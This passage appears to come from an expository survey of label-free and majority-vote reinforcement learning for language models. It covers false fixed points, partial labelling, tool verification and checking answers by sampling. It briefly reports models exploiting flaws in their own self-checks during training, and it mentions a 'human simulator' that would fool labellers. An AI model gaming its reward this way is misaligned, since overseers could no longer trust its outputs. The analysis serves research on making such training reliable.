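Suppose a system tracks a bank account that opened with $100. The owner deposits $20 on day 1 and $30 on day 2. To find a day's balance, the system adds that day's deposit to its answer for the day before. It gets the opening balance from the bank's records, so it settles on the correct balances, $120 and $150.

If the record wrongly gives the opening balance as $150, the system settles on $170 and $200. Every step is sound and the chain ends, but every balance is $50 too high. Comparing the balances with each other doesn't reveal the error, because the differences between them are right.

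Now suppose the opening balance is right, but the bank charges $1 a day and the rule leaves this out. The answer for day 1 is $1 too high, and by day 30 the error has grown to $30.

Finally, suppose nobody kept the opening balance. The system works out day 2's balance by adding $30 to day 1's, and day 1's by subtracting $30 from day 2's. Both steps turn a correct balance into another correct balance, but any two balances $30 apart are stable. The system could settle on $120 and $150, or on $1,000 and $1,030.

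### What consistency adds to a known answer

In the account with the loop, one bank statement settles both balances. If day 2's balance is $150, day 1's must be $120. Similarly, knowing that f(1) = 7 fixes every other value of a linear function. Without a rule linking the answers, each known answer would settle only one question.

How much one known answer settles depends on how many sets of answers the rules allow. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, if the rules allow only one set of answers and its exact opposite, one known answer is enough to choose between them. But the loss in contrast-consistent search allows all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, so one known answer doesn't determine any of the other 999.

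Choosing between a set of answers and its opposite takes more labels when neither is perfect. If a probe is right on 80% of questions, its opposite is right on 20%. Choosing by one random label identifies the better version 80% of the time, and choosing by the majority of 11 labels does so about 99% of the time.

A known answer can't distinguish between candidates that agree on it. Multiplying by 7 and multiplying by 8 both turn 0 into 0, so knowing f(0) doesn't help us choose between them. For the same reason, no number of labels for ordinary situations can separate the direct translator from the human simulator in the diamond example.

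### Checking a random sample

People can estimate how often a system is wrong by checking a random sample of its answers. If 1% of the answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 300 are right, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error would raise this limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 answers without an error.

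This assumes that the sample resembles the questions the system will face, and that the checker can recognise a wrong answer. The sample can also miss rare problems. Suppose one question in 1,000 involves a camera someone has tampered with, and the system gets all of these wrong. A sample of 300 questions would contain none of them 74% of the time.

A strong enough rule can replace most of the labels. Suppose a program satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) on 300 random pairs. We can then be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of pairs fail, so the program matches some linear function on at least about 98% of inputs. The most common value of f(1 + y) − f(y) is that function's value at 1. Comparing it with one known product, 7 × 1 = 7, shows whether the function is the right one. The tester needs one correct answer instead of 300, but can only limit the error rate to about 2% instead of 1%.

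### Remedies that add no new facts

Majority-vote training has no outside source of correct answers, and it often collapses. Shafayat and colleagues tried two remedies that don't supply one either.

In one setup, the original model voted once on every problem, and training used the results as labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes at every step, and accuracy was similar. A model that gives the same answer to everything no longer earns the full reward, because the stored labels differ from problem to problem.

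With stored labels, the target no longer depends on the model's current answers, so training can aim for only one set of final answers, the original majority answers. If a third of those were wrong, a third of the stored labels would stay wrong however long the training ran.

The other remedy was to train on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Shafayat and colleagues picked these either by the original model's accuracy or by how often its samples agreed, and the second method requires no answer key. Either way, the model did not collapse during three passes through the data, and it performed about as well as a model trained on correct answers to all the problems. The reward soon levelled off at around 0.9, which left little to learn from. They note that collapse could still happen with longer training.

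Early stopping uses correct answers only to choose among versions of the model, not to correct the labels used in training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used their correct answers to decide when to stop. Accuracy on other tests peaked at about the same step, so the chosen version was close to the best on those too. On DAPO, however, even the peak reached only about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on correct answers.

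### Where correct labels help most

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, combined labelled and unlabelled problems in training. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on mathematics tests:

| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, simply mixed | 39.2% to 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, with TraPO | 42.6% |
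| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, with TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

Training on a thousand correctly labelled problems gave better results than training on 45,000 unlabelled ones, and simply mixing the two added at most 0.6 points. TraPO instead uses the labelled problems to decide which majority answers to trust. Over the course of training, it tracks the share of samples that are correct on each labelled problem and the share that match the majority answer on each unlabelled one. It then trains on the unlabelled problems whose record most resembles the average labelled one. This evidence is indirect, since a false answer could spread among the samples at the same rate as a true one.

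The choice of problems to label matters too. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared methods that label only 20% of the problems. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 36.5% with no labels and 44.6% with every problem labelled. Labelling a random 20% gave 35.5%, no better than using no labels, while their own method, CARE, gave 43.6%.

CARE trains two small classifiers on the labels it has obtained so far. One estimates whether each majority answer is right, and CARE trains on the answers that seem most reliable. The other estimates how much a correct label would change the rewards on the remaining problems. CARE requests labels where the change would be largest and discards the rest.

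Discarding problems probably accounts for part of the gain, since the other selection methods also did better when they trained only on labelled problems. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used an answer key to remove only the wrong majority labels, and training remained stable. So wrong labels seem to have caused the collapse in these runs, even if their effects largely cancel in a single update.

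A correct label changes the rewards most when the samples split between the right answer and a more popular wrong one, because it then reverses every reward. If all the samples give the same wrong answer, the label changes nothing, because there is no better sample to reinforce. This kind of training therefore can't directly correct a completely self-consistent error, even when the correct answer is available, and someone would have to show the model a correct solution.

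### Letting a program check the answers

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) gave extra votes to answers that a program confirmed. For each of a model's responses, a second language model writes a short program to solve the problem, and the computer runs it. If the program's result matches the response, that response counts as several votes, and five votes worked best.

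Suppose 30 responses give the answer 12 and 20 give 15. If the programs confirm five of the responses that give 15 and none that give 12, then 15 wins by 40 votes to 30.

With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.8% with plain majority-vote training. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain is about one and a half problems. But the method beat plain majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test.

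A language model still has to turn the problem into code, so only running the program is external. Having a second model judge the responses without running code raised the AIME score to 18.3%, which accounted for half of the total gain. With code, the second model's verdicts were right only 73% of the time, and counting only the confirmed responses worked less well than counting all of them and giving the confirmed ones extra votes.

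A very small checker lowered average accuracy to 14.3%, from 15.7% with plain voting. It often copied the answer from the response into a program that only printed it.

The benefit was much larger for logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A model scored 52.1% before training, 48.6% after plain majority-vote training and 78.5% when a logic solver checked its answers.

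A model can check some of its own answers because they are much easier to check than to find. In the Countdown task, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 25 from 1, 3 and 8. Finding 3 × 8 + 1 takes a search, but checking it takes two steps of arithmetic. In one study, He and colleagues rewarded models for expressions that the models themselves judged correct. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the models exploited their own mistakes, but then recovered, and the true accuracy of the answers kept rising. For a model already trained to follow instructions, it rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

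He and colleagues call this an external reward, although it adds no new facts from outside. The check works because the model is already fairly reliable at the simple arithmetic it requires. Their other examples, such as running a program against tests or checking a formal proof, don't depend on the model's judgement, so they stay equally reliable as the model changes. These examples also include rewards for predicting existing text, which connect a model to what people have written, whether or not it is true.

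A biased check can replace one false fixed point with another. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a model that repeatedly fits a line to data it has generated. Before each fit, a verifier discards points too far from its own estimate of the line. They prove that the model ends up at the verifier's estimate, and that the verifier's strictness affects only how fast it gets there. If the true slope is 2 and the verifier's estimate is 2.2, a model that starts at 3 improves, but one that starts at 2.1 gets worse.

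*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that imperfect checks still prevented collapse in tests on news summaries and matrix calculations. As with majority-vote labels, errors do the most harm when they all point the same way. Wilson and colleagues found that a learned reward model, which favours the same kind of response on every problem, moved training measurably away from the direction that correct labels would give.

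### Tests for a false fixed point

Three tests might reveal that a stable set of answers is false. We can restart the system from different answers, change a fact and see whether the answers follow, or check some answers against an outside source. The bank account shows which faults each test would expose:

| Fault | Restart | Change a deposit | Check one balance with the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
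| Wrong opening balance | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| Daily fee left out | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| Loop, settled on wrong balances | Exposed | Missed | Exposed |
| "$0" for every day | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |

Changing the fee would expose the missing fee, but only if somebody thought of changing it.

The evidence that restarts can expose wrong answers is indirect. Hu's groups of models usually reached a correct consensus if they began mostly right and rarely did if they began mostly wrong, so restarting them from different answers would have revealed a problem. We learn less when restarts agree, because the tree system with the misnamed root reached the same wrong answers from every start.

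Akyürek and colleagues' experiment with false facts resembles the test of changing a fact. The model gave the answers implied by the false facts far more often after deductive closure training than after ordinary training. The test can therefore show whether answers depend on the facts supplied, but not that they are true, since here the model that followed the facts more closely gave more false answers.

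Training also produces warning signs that can be detected without an answer key. In the runs by Shafayat et al., the reward and the model's distance from its original version both jumped as accuracy collapsed. He et al. propose a related test that uses how soon a model collapses under majority-vote training to predict how much it would gain from training with correct answers. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse by how often the rewards match those that correct answers would give.

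When people can check only some answers, they correct more errors by starting with the inconsistent ones, even though further sampling won't expose the errors in consistent ones. In Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's finance study, checking 100 inconsistent answers would reveal about 34 errors, compared with about 6 for 100 consistent answers.

But people who use consistency as a filter will rely on the answers that pass, so they need to know how often those are wrong. At the study's error rate of 5.8%, a random sample of 50 consistent answers would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

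### When there is nothing to check against

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give creative writing and complex interactions with an environment as examples of tasks that may have several valid outcomes. They warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence.

When nobody can verify the answers, a second model can substitute for a check. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) bases the reward on a second model's uncertainty. The training target then no longer comes from the model being trained, but that model can still learn any error that the second model shares with it or introduces.

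People can also check the parts of a question that have known answers. In Christiano and colleagues' example of choosing between two public transit designs, they could compare the predicted costs and journey times with those of existing lines. This would test the simple answers but not how the system combines them. Two systems could agree on every cost and journey time but recommend different designs because they weight journey time differently, and no measurement of the lines would settle which is right.
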